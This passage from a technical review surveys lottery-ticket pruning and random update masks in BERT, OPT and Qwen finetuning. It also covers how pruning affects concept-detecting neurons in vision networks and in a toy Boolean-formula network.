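Researchers did compare the masks for language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns to fill in hidden words in ordinary text (pretraining). Users then train it briefly on their own task (finetuning). In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) ran iterative magnitude pruning on a BERT with 110 million weights and reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values after each round.

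The table shows some of the smallest tickets they found. All scores are out of 100, and on CoLA guessing scores 0.

| Task | Density | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, new weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 30% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 10% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 60% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
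| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Filling in hidden words | 30% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 |

A ticket counts here if its score is within one standard deviation of the full model's. If it must score at least the full model's average, the smallest QQP ticket has a density of 30% and the smallest SQuAD ticket has a density of 80%.

Chen and colleagues describe these as winning tickets at initialization, but the initial weights come from a million steps of pretraining. This makes the result closer to rewinding than to Frankle and Carbin's original finding, and may explain why rewinding to a later point brought no clear gain. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly weaker result for models that handle both pictures and text, where subnetworks with 30–50% of the weights kept 99% of the accuracy.

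Random masks did much worse than tickets on all the tasks in the table, so a BERT ticket's performance depends on which weights it keeps, not just how many. Tickets for different tasks were almost the same, with more than 90% overlap in the weights they removed, compared with about 54% expected by chance at a density of 30%. Finetuning probably moves the pretrained weights so little that magnitude pruning mostly removes the ones that were small to begin with. A mask made by pruning the pretrained weights without further training transferred about as well as the best finetuned ticket.

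Yet these similar tickets transferred badly. At a density of 30%, the ticket from MNLI did as well as the target's own ticket on four other tasks, while the ticket from MRPC, a small paraphrasing task, did so on only one. The ticket from filling in hidden words had the least similar mask, but it matched or beat the target's own ticket on every task. Having more training text doesn't fully explain this, because when Chen and colleagues limited the search to 8,576 examples, as many as CoLA has, the resulting ticket still scored 44.2 on CoLA, compared with 39.4 for CoLA's own.

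Even with a 90% overlap, two masks that each keep 33 million of BERT's 110 million weights can each include about 4 million that the other lacks. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two tickets can do the same job.

### Interchangeable attention heads

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) removed larger parts of BERT as well as single weights. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons. They estimated how strongly the loss depended on each head and block, then removed the least important ones for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score.

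They called what remained the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they chose a random subnetwork of the same size and a "bad" one, made of the removed parts plus enough of the kept parts to match the size. They reset all three to the pretrained weights and finetuned them again. They repeated the comparison with magnitude pruning of single weights.

| Task | Full BERT | Heads and blocks: good / random / bad | Single weights: good / random / bad |
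| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 84 | 80 / 79 / 80 | 84 / 76 / 62 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 92 | 89 / 84 / 77 | 91 / 81 / 61 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93 | 87 / 89 / 86 | 92 / 83 / 82 |
| CoLA | 56 | 50 / 42 / 41 | 54 / 16 / 2 |

The choice of individual weights mattered a great deal, much more than the choice of heads and blocks, at least on MNLI and SST-2.

The bad subnetworks partly overlapped with the good ones, however. Most good subnetworks kept over half the model, so bad ones of the same size had to include parts of them. If a good subnetwork kept 60% of the model, for instance, the bad one would combine the removed 40% with another 20% of the model taken from the good subnetwork.

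A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Prasanna and colleagues took only the heads and blocks that survived under all five random seeds and compared them with equally small sets of the parts least likely to survive. For most tasks, the survivors held 10–26% of the weights. On MNLI, the survivors scored 76 after finetuning and the parts least likely to survive scored 77. On CoLA, the scores were 49 and 13. The parts least likely to survive did nearly as well as the survivors on six of nine tasks.

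Before this second round of finetuning, both sets had scored no better than guessing on MNLI, so neither contained a working solution, though both could learn one. The pretrained weights still helped. The bad subnetworks averaged 15 points more than randomly pruned BERTs with random starting weights.

Which heads survived also changed from run to run, even on the same task. Agreement between five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.15–0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Prasanna and colleagues explain that most heads had similarly low importance scores, so pruning could remove any of them with about equal success. The survivors were no more likely than other heads to have attention patterns that might carry grammatical information. This was a crude test based on the shape of the patterns, and the researchers note that combinations of heads could still carry such information.

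### Deleting weights and freezing them

All the masks so far delete weights. Research on finetuning often uses an update mask instead, which leaves every weight in the network and only limits which ones can change. With an update mask m, the network computes f(x; θ) as usual, and each training step changes the weights to

θ − η · (m ⊙ ∂L/∂θ)

In the earlier example of a single neuron, pruning all but the first weight cut the output from 3 to 1. An update mask that selects the same weight leaves the output at 3, because the other three weights still contribute to it. If training then raises the selected weight from 0.5 to 0.6, the output becomes 3.2.

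A pruning mask of all zeros destroys a network, but an update mask of all zeros leaves a pretrained model exactly as capable as before. An update mask should therefore be judged by how much it improves the model over its pretrained state.

### Which weights finetuning changes

Even without a mask, some kinds of finetuning leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning. Usually in this training, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and high-scoring answers are made more likely. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights the same, compared with only 6–15% for supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

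Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training text. Reinforcement learning mostly uses text that the model wrote or could easily have written, so the model has to change less. They count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. But the models store weights with only two or three significant digits, so some weights may look unchanged because rounding removed a small change.

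The changes were spread across the model, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The changes also had almost full rank, which means they did not reduce to a few patterns repeated across each matrix.

Next, they repeated the training with an update mask that froze every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The new models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 with one training method (DPO) and 72.2 against 69.8 with another (PRIME). 94% of the weights ended up equal to the originals with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, but these figures include the frozen weights, which match automatically. Only about a fifth of the weights could change in the PRIME run, so the 9.5% that differed make up nearly half of those. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001, but this is only meaningful if training moved many of them further than that.

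Two reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds changed some of the same weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance (a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.43 instead of 0.22). Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to change some weights than others, but the overlap doesn't show that those weights have to change for training to work.

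### Random update masks

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested whether supervised finetuning needs particular weights. They finetuned models from OPT, a family of language models from Meta, on 11 tasks with 1,000 examples each. They used random masks to select which weights could change, drawing only from two of the matrices in each attention layer. The table gives average scores by the share of the model's weights that could change.

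| Model | All weights | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125m | 62.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT-1.3b | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT-13b | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

The largest model did nearly as well as with full finetuning when only about 130,000 of its 13 billion weights could change. With more training data, the 1.3-billion-weight model did worse when fewer of its weights could change. Trained on the full training set for MultiRC, a reading task, it scored 81.2 when all its weights could change, 80.1 when 0.1% could and 72.2 when 0.001% could.

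In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (February 2026) extended the test to reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on maths problems and on sorting names alphabetically. They drew 20 random masks, each letting only 1% of the weights in every matrix change. Nearly all the runs with these masks matched or beat reinforcement learning on all the weights.

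The masks all worked despite having so little in common. Any two had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as random masks of this size always do. The paper reports 20 successes out of 20, so one could be 95% confident that at least 86% of all such masks would succeed, and the number of possible masks is astronomical.

Adewuyi and colleagues then tried five masks at each of several lower densities. These are some of the settings for the 1.5-billion-weight model and the general pattern of results across models and tasks.

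| Share that can change | Number of weights | Learning rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.5 billion | 0.000001 | Baseline |
| 1% | 15 million | 0.0001 | Equal or better |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 0.001 | About equal |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.004 | Sharply worse |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | 0.01 | Collapse |

The learning rates differ by a factor of up to 10,000 because Adewuyi and colleagues tuned them separately. A random mask therefore works if it is given a suitable learning rate. Training also collapsed more often with random masks than without masks, and the researchers think this explains why results varied so much at the lowest densities. They used the same training seed throughout, so the experiments don't show how the variation between masks compares with the ordinary variation between runs.

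Location still matters to some extent. On every task, a random mask covering 1% of the weights beat masks of the same size confined to the first or last layer. The results therefore apply to masks spread over the whole model, but not to every possible set of weights.

### Why so few weights might be enough

Suppose a model's answers depend only on the sum of 1,000 weights, and training has to raise that sum by 1. It could raise every weight by 0.001, ten weights by 0.1 each, or a single weight by 1. Any subset of the weights works, but a smaller subset needs larger changes to each weight, which would also explain the higher learning rates.

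Adewuyi and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning is a case of this kind, with a few dozen important combinations of weights instead of one. Their argument uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its possible answers move. If a training step changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the divergence is about

½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the answers are to changes in the weights. The methods they use keep this divergence small at every step. The argument then makes three assumptions:

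- Nearly all the sensitivity lies in r directions, where r is tiny compared with the number of weights.
- Each of these directions involves many weights, and no single weight dominates.
- Each training step is small.

A large enough random set of weights, with more than r members, can then probably reproduce any useful step closely.

To estimate r, they saved the smaller model's gradient at 150 training steps and found that these gradients had an effective rank of about 44. But 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions, so the estimate had to be far below the model's 490 million weights. They call the second assumption plausible but difficult to verify.

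The estimate also doesn't match the point where performance breaks down. Under the theory, training should fail when fewer than r weights can change, but the smaller model's performance fell sharply at about 49,000 weights, over 1,000 times the estimated rank. Perhaps the important directions shift during training, so a whole run needs many more of them than a single step. This could also help reconcile the result with the nearly full-rank changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Adewuyi and colleagues respond that they measured gradients rather than the total change in the weights, and that a full-rank matrix can still have most of its size in a few directions.

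Random masks also work in supervised finetuning, which doesn't limit how far each step can move the model's answers, so that limit may not be the main reason they work. Xu and Zhang offer an explanation that doesn't depend on it. They found that the loss curves less sharply when fewer weights can change, so large steps remain stable. Large steps are also necessary, because the solution lies further from the starting point when so few weights can change.

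### Where a change can be made

Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that pretraining "delocalizes" knowledge across the model's weights, and that this is why random masks succeed. Their experiments can't show this, because the model still uses the frozen 99% of its weights to compute every answer.

A model could store each capital city in its own neuron and then be finetuned to write its answers in uppercase. Twenty random update masks might each be enough for that, since training could adjust the output in many places. The model would still depend on a single neuron for Paris. The masks could succeed just as well if the model spread each city over a thousand neurons, so their success doesn't help determine which way the model stores capitals.

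Random masks do badly at pruning, which can remove weights that store knowledge. When BERT kept only a random 30% of its weights, it scored 15 points below the full model on MNLI, even after finetuning. OPT-1.3b matched full finetuning on average when only a random 0.1% of its weights could change. The models and tasks differ, but OPT could also still use the other 99.9% of its weights. Xu and Zhang likewise say that a sparse mask leaves too little capacity for pretraining but enough to adapt a pretrained model.

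The third step in the argument from tickets to neurons is that many different subsets can do the same job. This is well supported for small adjustments to a pretrained model, but less so for the weights that a pruned network has to run on. In BERT, heads and blocks are often interchangeable, but individual weights are not.

Adewuyi and colleagues also expect random masks to cause more forgetting than ordinary reinforcement learning, because a random mask may expose weights that ordinary training would leave alone and that matter most to what the model already knows. They haven't tested this. If they are right, pretrained knowledge depends on some weights much more than on others, which would be in some tension with the idea that knowledge is delocalized.

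## Concept-detecting neurons before and after pruning

Most ticket experiments described so far did not examine what individual neurons respond to, so they can't show whether a ticket's neurons are readable.

### How a ticket's connections spread over neurons

The argument from tickets to neurons assumes that a ticket spans many or all of the neurons. In Lenet, incoming connections do spread about evenly across neurons, whether the network is trained with Adam or SGD. With 21% of the connections left, a neuron in the first hidden layer would still take input from about 165 of the 784 pixels.

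Outgoing connections are distributed much less evenly. With Adam, some neurons keep far more of them than others, which suggests that some features are much more useful to the next layer. The input pixels also fall into two groups, a larger one that keeps many connections and a smaller one, probably those at the blank edges, that keeps few.

Both patterns can occur in the same mask. In the example below, neurons A to D feed into neurons 1 to 4.

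| | From A | From B | From C | From D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mask leaves neurons 1 to 4 with two of their four inputs each, but A feeds all of them and D feeds none. D can therefore no longer affect the output, however many incoming weights it keeps. As a result, counting incoming connections can overstate how many neurons a ticket uses.

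### Network dissection

A common test for concept units is network dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe in detail. (This is a different Zhou from the one who studied supermasks.) The test uses a collection of images called Broden, in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels. The test works as follows:

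1. Run the images through the network and record one unit's activity at every position in every image.
2. Find the level of activity that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's activity map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that level.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
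5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above a threshold.

The score is called intersection over union (IoU), and is the same calculation as the Jaccard overlap between two masks. Zhou, Bau and colleagues set the threshold at 0.04, and the pruning study described below used 0.05.

Suppose the images have 20,000 pixels in all, so that 100 of them are marked for a given unit.

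| Concept | Labelled pixels | Marked and labelled | Marked or labelled | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Car | 1,900 | 90 | 1,910 | 0.047 |
| Sky | 6,000 | 5 | 6,095 | 0.001 |

The unit counts as a wheel detector. Although 90 of its 100 marked pixels are on cars, its score for "car" is low because cars cover a much larger area of the images than the marked pixels do.

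The threshold is lenient. If a unit marked 100 pixels and only 11 of them fell within a concept covering 110 pixels, the IoU would be 0.055 and the unit would pass. People also disagree with some of the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the human descriptions.

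A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden will score badly on the test, and a unit that matches several concepts is labeled with only the best match. Because the test uses only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activity, a concept unit could respond to something quite different at lower levels.

### Neurons compared with random mixtures

If a network stored its features in arbitrary groups of neurons, we would have no reason to expect single neurons to match concepts better than random combinations of neurons. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer's activity.

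If one neuron responds to wheels with activity w and another responds to sky with activity s, a rotation could replace these activities with (w + s)/√2 and (w − s)/√2. No information is lost, because adding the two new activities and dividing by √2 gives back w. But each new neuron responds to both wheels and sky.

Applying a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of different concepts with a matching unit by 80%. The rotated layer was still about as useful for the task, since retraining the later layers gave an accuracy of 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

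This is strong evidence that AlexNet's individual neurons are unusually easy to interpret compared with mixtures of them, since mixtures could have done the task equally well. Some neurons may still have more than one meaning. The test also matched 20% of the concepts in random mixtures, so some matches would appear even without specialized neurons.

### Frankle and Bau's pruned ResNet-50

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) combined network dissection with lottery ticket pruning. They considered whether pruning would leave the neurons' interpretability unchanged, increase it by removing clutter, or reduce it by forcing the network to compress its features.

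They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from three random initializations and pruned 20% of the remaining weights per round, with rewinding. This leaves every neuron in place, so the pruned network could in principle have as many concept units as the original. They then dissected 2,048 units late in the network.

Accuracy matched the full network's down to a density of 16.8%. It was about one percentage point lower at 10% and then fell more steeply. In all three networks, the number of concept units also held steady down to 16.8% and then gradually declined, as did the number of different concepts they detected. Detectors for scenes and objects appeared and disappeared more than those for simpler concepts, and were more likely to be lost under extreme pruning.

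Frankle and Bau write in the abstract that the concepts and units hold up until more than 90% of the weights are gone, but in the main text they place the start of the decline just after 16.8% density, when about 83% are gone. The two statements are compatible if the early losses are small, but 16.8% is the safer figure.

After pruning 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the original concept units were still concept units, and about 70% of those kept the same concept. So of every 100 original concept units, about 56 kept their concept, 24 had a new one and 20 no longer passed the test. Since the total stayed nearly level, other units must have become concept units in almost the same number as those that stopped passing.

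Whether 56% is high depends on the rate expected by chance, which Frankle and Bau don't give. If half of all units passed the test, then half of the original concept units would pass again even if the roles were reassigned at random, so the 80% is hard to judge without knowing the share of all units that pass. Keeping the same concept is much less likely to happen by chance, because there are so many concepts.

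Shared early training, rather than chance or a lasting role, could also explain why a neuron detects the same concept before and after pruning. The full and pruned networks share the weights from the rewinding point, and some neurons may already have begun to specialize by then. To separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining, one could retrain the *full* network from the same early point, with the images in a new order, and count how many neurons kept their concepts. Two copies of the full ResNet-50 that split this early end up in different low-error regions, so some of its neurons might well change concept without any pruning.

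The nearest available comparison comes from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, who took AlexNets trained on either objects or scenes and trained them further on the other. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of 256 units (54%) kept their concept when the network moved from objects to scenes, and 135 (53%) did when it moved from scenes to objects. These shares are close to Frankle and Bau's 56%, but they count all units rather than just the original concept units, and the networks started from fully trained weights and had to learn a new task.

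### What this does to the argument

Frankle and Bau examined both a ticket and the neurons of the same network, and their result counts against inferring that neurons are unreadable because tickets are spread out. The network kept its readable neurons after losing five-sixths of its weights, even though the weights it relied on had changed a great deal. It could instead have kept its accuracy but lost its concept units, as the rotated AlexNet did.

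The result also gives no sign that pruning exposes a simpler network underneath, because pruning produced no extra concept-detecting neurons. Frankle and Bau conclude that the weights a network doesn't need for accuracy are also unnecessary for its interpretability.

They tested only one design and one way of retraining, as they acknowledge. Standard fine-tuning might preserve the original concept units better or might leave the network less able to form new ones. Pruning whole neurons could also have different effects.

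### Concept units without training

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) inspected neurons after pruning but before retraining. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in eight stages, removing 40% of the remaining weights at a time and resetting the rest to their original random values.

They used a different test, CLIP-Dissect, which needs no pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the word that best fits the images that activate a neuron. A neuron counts as readable if the match is good enough.

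In the network's last group of layers, the share of readable neurons rose over successive rounds of pruning, even though the remaining weights still had their random starting values. By the fourth round, some neurons that had been unreadable after the first detected simple concepts such as colours. The number of texture detectors fell.

This need not conflict with Frankle and Bau's finding that pruning creates no extra concept units, because they compared trained networks with each other, while Khan and colleagues compared untrained networks with and without a mask. A mask can make an untrained network better at recognizing digits, so it is not surprising that a mask can also create a few colour detectors. These detectors may add nothing to what training would have produced.

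The mask may not have to carry information about the images to have this effect. A neuron with only a few inputs left might respond to simpler things whichever inputs it keeps. Comparing the mask with random masks of the same density would test this.

### Different concepts for the same bird

Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*. They pruned a ResNet-50 that identifies 200 bird species and an Inception-V3 that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, removing 10% of the remaining weights in each of 15 rounds.

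They used concept bottleneck models to study which concepts each network relied on. For each concept, such as "grey breast", they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the network's internal activity. Another simple classifier then predicted the species from these concepts alone, and its largest weights indicated which concepts mattered most.

| | Full network | 23% density |
| --- | --- | --- |
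| House sparrow | Grey breast, black upperparts, brown primary colour | Grey breast, notched tail, cone-shaped bill |
| Elegant tern | Dagger-shaped bill, capped head, grey wings | Dagger-shaped bill, capped head, white back |
| Malignant lesion | Blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks, regression structures | Atypical pigment network, typical pigment network, irregular streaks |

The lesion result is the most worrying, because a typical pigment network is not a sign of malignancy. Ghosh and Batmanghelich also used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. For some birds, the heavily pruned network's map included the background as well as the bird. They suggest these changes may explain why pruning made the networks less accurate.

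However, the bird network's accuracy had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% by the time about 28% of the weights remained, so the heavily pruned versions are not matching subnetworks. Frankle and Bau's concept units also declined once accuracy did, so the two studies agree more than they seem to.

The lists of concepts are also unstable. The full network's top concepts for the white pelican include a white upper tail. At 73% density they are a yellow belly, a yellow primary colour and yellow underparts, and at 23% they include white wings. Many of the concepts overlap, so small changes in the classifier's weights could reorder them without much change in what the network itself uses. Retraining the full network and listing its concepts again would show how much the lists vary without pruning.

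In one of their results, however, the concept model identified 66% of the birds correctly at about 28% density, compared with 48% for the pruned network whose activity it used as input. The network's internal activity still contained a good deal of information about the birds that its own final classifier failed to use. But the concept classifiers used the activity of many neurons at once, so the result doesn't show whether any single neuron was readable.

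### Readability depends on the measure

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet in several ways and measured how predictable its units were. Their score estimates how well someone could guess which new images will excite a unit after seeing images that excite it strongly or weakly. It had almost no relationship with the amount of pruning (a correlation of 0.092).

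That agrees with Frankle and Bau, but networks that had not been retrained after pruning could also score highly, even with accuracy as low as 0.1%. A readable neuron therefore doesn't necessarily help the network do its task. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network that mostly distinguishes colours might have very predictable units and still be useless at recognizing objects.

In trained networks too, readability can change without a matching change in accuracy. Khan and colleagues tried a training method that encourages neurons to detect a wider variety of concepts. It raised the number of readable neurons from about 106 to 148 in a ResNet-18, but lowered it from about 544 to 361 in a ResNet-50. Accuracy improved by less than a percentage point in both.

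Different tests can give the same neuron different labels. In another of their networks, CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 373 as a texture detector, while network dissection labelled it "amphitheatre".

Two studies from 2025 looked at larger patterns instead of single neurons. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 by up to 70% with almost no loss of accuracy (84.0%, versus 84.2% for the full network). They used CRAFT, a method that breaks the network's activity into a few recurring patterns, each spread over many units. For pictures of parachutes, the full network's main patterns corresponded to things like a coloured canopy against the sky. At 30% pruning, the patterns began to mix parachutes with water or unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant.

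This is the best evidence in these studies that pruning can blur concepts without much loss of accuracy. But Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and for only one category. CRAFT also extracts a new set of patterns from each network, so a mixed pattern could be made up of neurons that each respond to one concept.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured whether heat maps of the pixels that influence a network's answer fell on the right object. In two ResNets, the scores stayed level or rose as pruning reduced accuracy, while in two vision transformers they generally fell. The ResNets also had "sweet spots" where light pruning improved both accuracy and the maps. These occurred with 15% of weights removed for ResNet-18 and about 26% for ResNet-50. Because the scores measure the influence of pixels, they could change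 even if every neuron kept its concept.

### Retraining without pruning

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) included the control that the earlier studies lacked, a full network that got the same further training without pruning. The main experiments used DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The pruned networks kept their trained weights, unlike in a lottery ticket experiment, and then trained for two more passes through the images.

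For each of 100 categories, Zhang scored the 50 most important neurons near the output. One score, discriminability, measures how well a neuron's activity separates the category from others, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). Another, label entropy, measures how many categories a neuron responds to. An entropy of 3.23 means the neuron responds as broadly as one that responds equally to about 25 of 1,000 categories.

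| Network | Accuracy | Discriminability | Label entropy | Equivalent number of categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.7% | 0.853 | 3.23 | 25 |
| Further training only | 81.6% | 0.773 | 3.40 | 30 |
| 70% pruned, further training | 80.4% | 0.791 | 3.39 | 30 |
| 90% pruned, further training | 61.5% | 0.774 | 3.80 | 45 |

The neurons are less selective with 70% of the weights removed, but the second row shows that the extra training accounts for the whole loss. The pruned network's neurons separate the categories slightly better than the control's, though this gain isn't reliable, since pruning had the opposite effect in a second transformer, DeiT-B. At 90% pruning, the neurons respond to noticeably more categories, but accuracy has also collapsed by then.

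Pruning made the weights more modular, with stronger connections within groups of neurons than between them, but the neurons didn't become easier to interpret. Probes limited to a few neurons also gave no evidence that information about the categories had spread over more neurons, at least up to 70% pruning.

Zhang also tested whether each category depends on particular parts of the network. For each category, Zhang found a set of internal elements, including neurons and attention outputs, that was enough to reproduce the network's decisions about that category. These sets held about 15% of the network's 74,160 elements. Zhang then pruned 70% of the original network's weights without retraining and restored only the deleted weights inside one category's set. Across categories, this undid 93% of the damage, measured by the drop in the log probability of the right answer. Restoring the same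 number of weights in random sets, or in sets for other categories, undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, pruning cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the deleted weights in its set returned accuracy to 92%.

So particular weights matter for alligators, and not just any large enough group could replace them. But an average set contains about 11,000 elements, so this isn't evidence that a single neuron stores the network's knowledge of alligators.

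## Small models whose features can be read

Network dissection misses any concept that isn't on its list. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem, because the researcher knows which features the task requires and can look for each one in the weights. Bebchuk and Shavit built such a network to find out what a winning ticket preserves.

### A network that evaluates Boolean formulas

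The network's inputs are variables that are either on or off, arranged in clauses of four. The right answer is "true" if all four variables in at least one clause are on. If the clauses are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, the right answer is "true" when variables 1 to 4 are on, but not when only 1, 2, 5 and 6 are on.

A ReLU neuron can detect a clause by giving each of the clause's four variables a weight of 1 and subtracting 3 from the total, which leaves a positive number only when all four are on. In the trained networks, neurons that raise the score for "true" tend to have four positive weights for a clause, a pattern called 4P. Neurons that lower the score tend to have one positive and three negative weights, called 3N1P, so they respond when one variable is on and the other three are off, which is evidence against the clause. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes. A neuron can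 carry codes for several clauses, and those clauses can also have codes in other neurons.

The neurons don't receive the variables directly, however. A first layer, C₀, mixes the variables together, as the earlier layers of a deep network would, and the neurons' weights W₁ apply to the mixture. To see how each original variable affects each neuron, one multiplies the two:

C₁ = W₁ · C₀

After training, W₁ has no visible structure, but the codes stand out in C₁. One neuron has four mixed inputs, each of which adds some variables and subtracts others.

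| Mixed input | Neuron's weight | Effect of variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total (row of C₁) | | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Bebchuk and Shavit measure how far such a row is from a code by counting wrong signs. Only the second number in (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, 0.8) has the wrong sign for 4P, so the distance is 1. The nearest 3N1P pattern disagrees in two places, so that distance is 2. In symbols, the distance from a row u to a code is

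d(u, T) = the smallest number of positions r where tᵣuᵣ < τ, over all patterns t in T

where T is the set of sign patterns that count as the code (one for 4P, four for 3N1P). The threshold τ makes a number count as wrong if it has the right sign but is too weak. A distance of 0 is an exact code, and a distance of 1 is a near-code.

Near-codes are common by chance, because 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns are within one sign of 4P and 11 are within one sign of a 3N1P pattern. A random network will have many of them, so the useful question is whether they are in the right places.

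### What pruning does to the features

Suppose we prune the neuron in the table to a density of 25%, keeping only its largest weight, 0.4. Its row of C₁ becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which is an exact 4P code. Deleting three weights changes the neuron's response to every variable, without any training.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs, where the mask kept the 25% of weights in W₁ that were largest after training.

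| Network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full network, trained | 0.978 |
| Trained weights, masked | 0.725 |
| Starting weights, masked | 0.856 |
| Ticket after retraining | 0.963 |

The third row shows the supermask effect, which we can trace in this network to the many new codes that masking the starting weights created. The second row is more surprising, since the same mask worked worse on trained weights than on untrained ones. The trained codes depended on whole rows of W₁, including the small weights, so removing those weights destroyed some codes. The weights in this ticket were enough to learn the task, but the trained network also needed weights outside the ticket to perform it.

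Because masking changes the features so much, Bebchuk and Shavit define a ticket by its features, as a set of locations where a code or near-code is present after masking and from which training succeeds. Each location pairs a neuron with a clause. Several masks can produce the same set. Some masks chosen for their closeness to codes overlapped less with the usual magnitude mask than a comparison mask did, yet trained to higher accuracy or produced more exact codes. The magnitude mask also lost part of its advantage when they redrew the starting weights, as expected if its codes depend on the weights it came from.

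### A ticket compared with a random mask

Another experiment adds neurons while keeping the number of weights in W₁ fixed. A layer with 16 inputs and 16 neurons has 256 weights. With 32 neurons it has 512, so a mask removes half of them to get back to 256. In this experiment, the ticket's mask is based on an estimate of how much each weight matters to the loss, rather than on the weight's size. The results are averages over five random seeds and three kinds of mixing layer.

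| Layer | Weights | Accuracy | Exact codes | Full layer's codes found on the same neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 neurons, full | 256 | 0.707 | 46 | |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 98 | 20% |
| 32 neurons, ticket | 256 | 0.767 | 107 | 53% |
| 32 neurons, full | 512 | 0.771 | 106 | |

Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons, even with a random mask, produced nearly half of the improvement from the narrow layer to the full wide one. Choosing the right weights accounted for most of the rest.

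Before training, about 37% of all locations had a code or near-code in both the ticket and the random mask. Of the locations that ended up with exact codes, 69% already had one in the ticket, compared with 55% under the random mask. Rewinding the ticket to epoch 10 instead of the start raised this share to 79%, though its accuracy rose only to 0.769.

This is a fairly direct test of the argument from tickets to neurons. The mask keeps half the weights of every neuron, so the ticket spans all the neurons by design. The random mask keeps a quite different subset and also does reasonably well. Yet it is still possible to list what each neuron responds to. The list usually has more than one entry, since 107 codes over 32 neurons is about three per neuron. A researcher who expected one meaning per neuron would therefore be misled. Reading the list also requires knowing C₀, which researchers don't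 have for a real deep network.

### Competition for neurons

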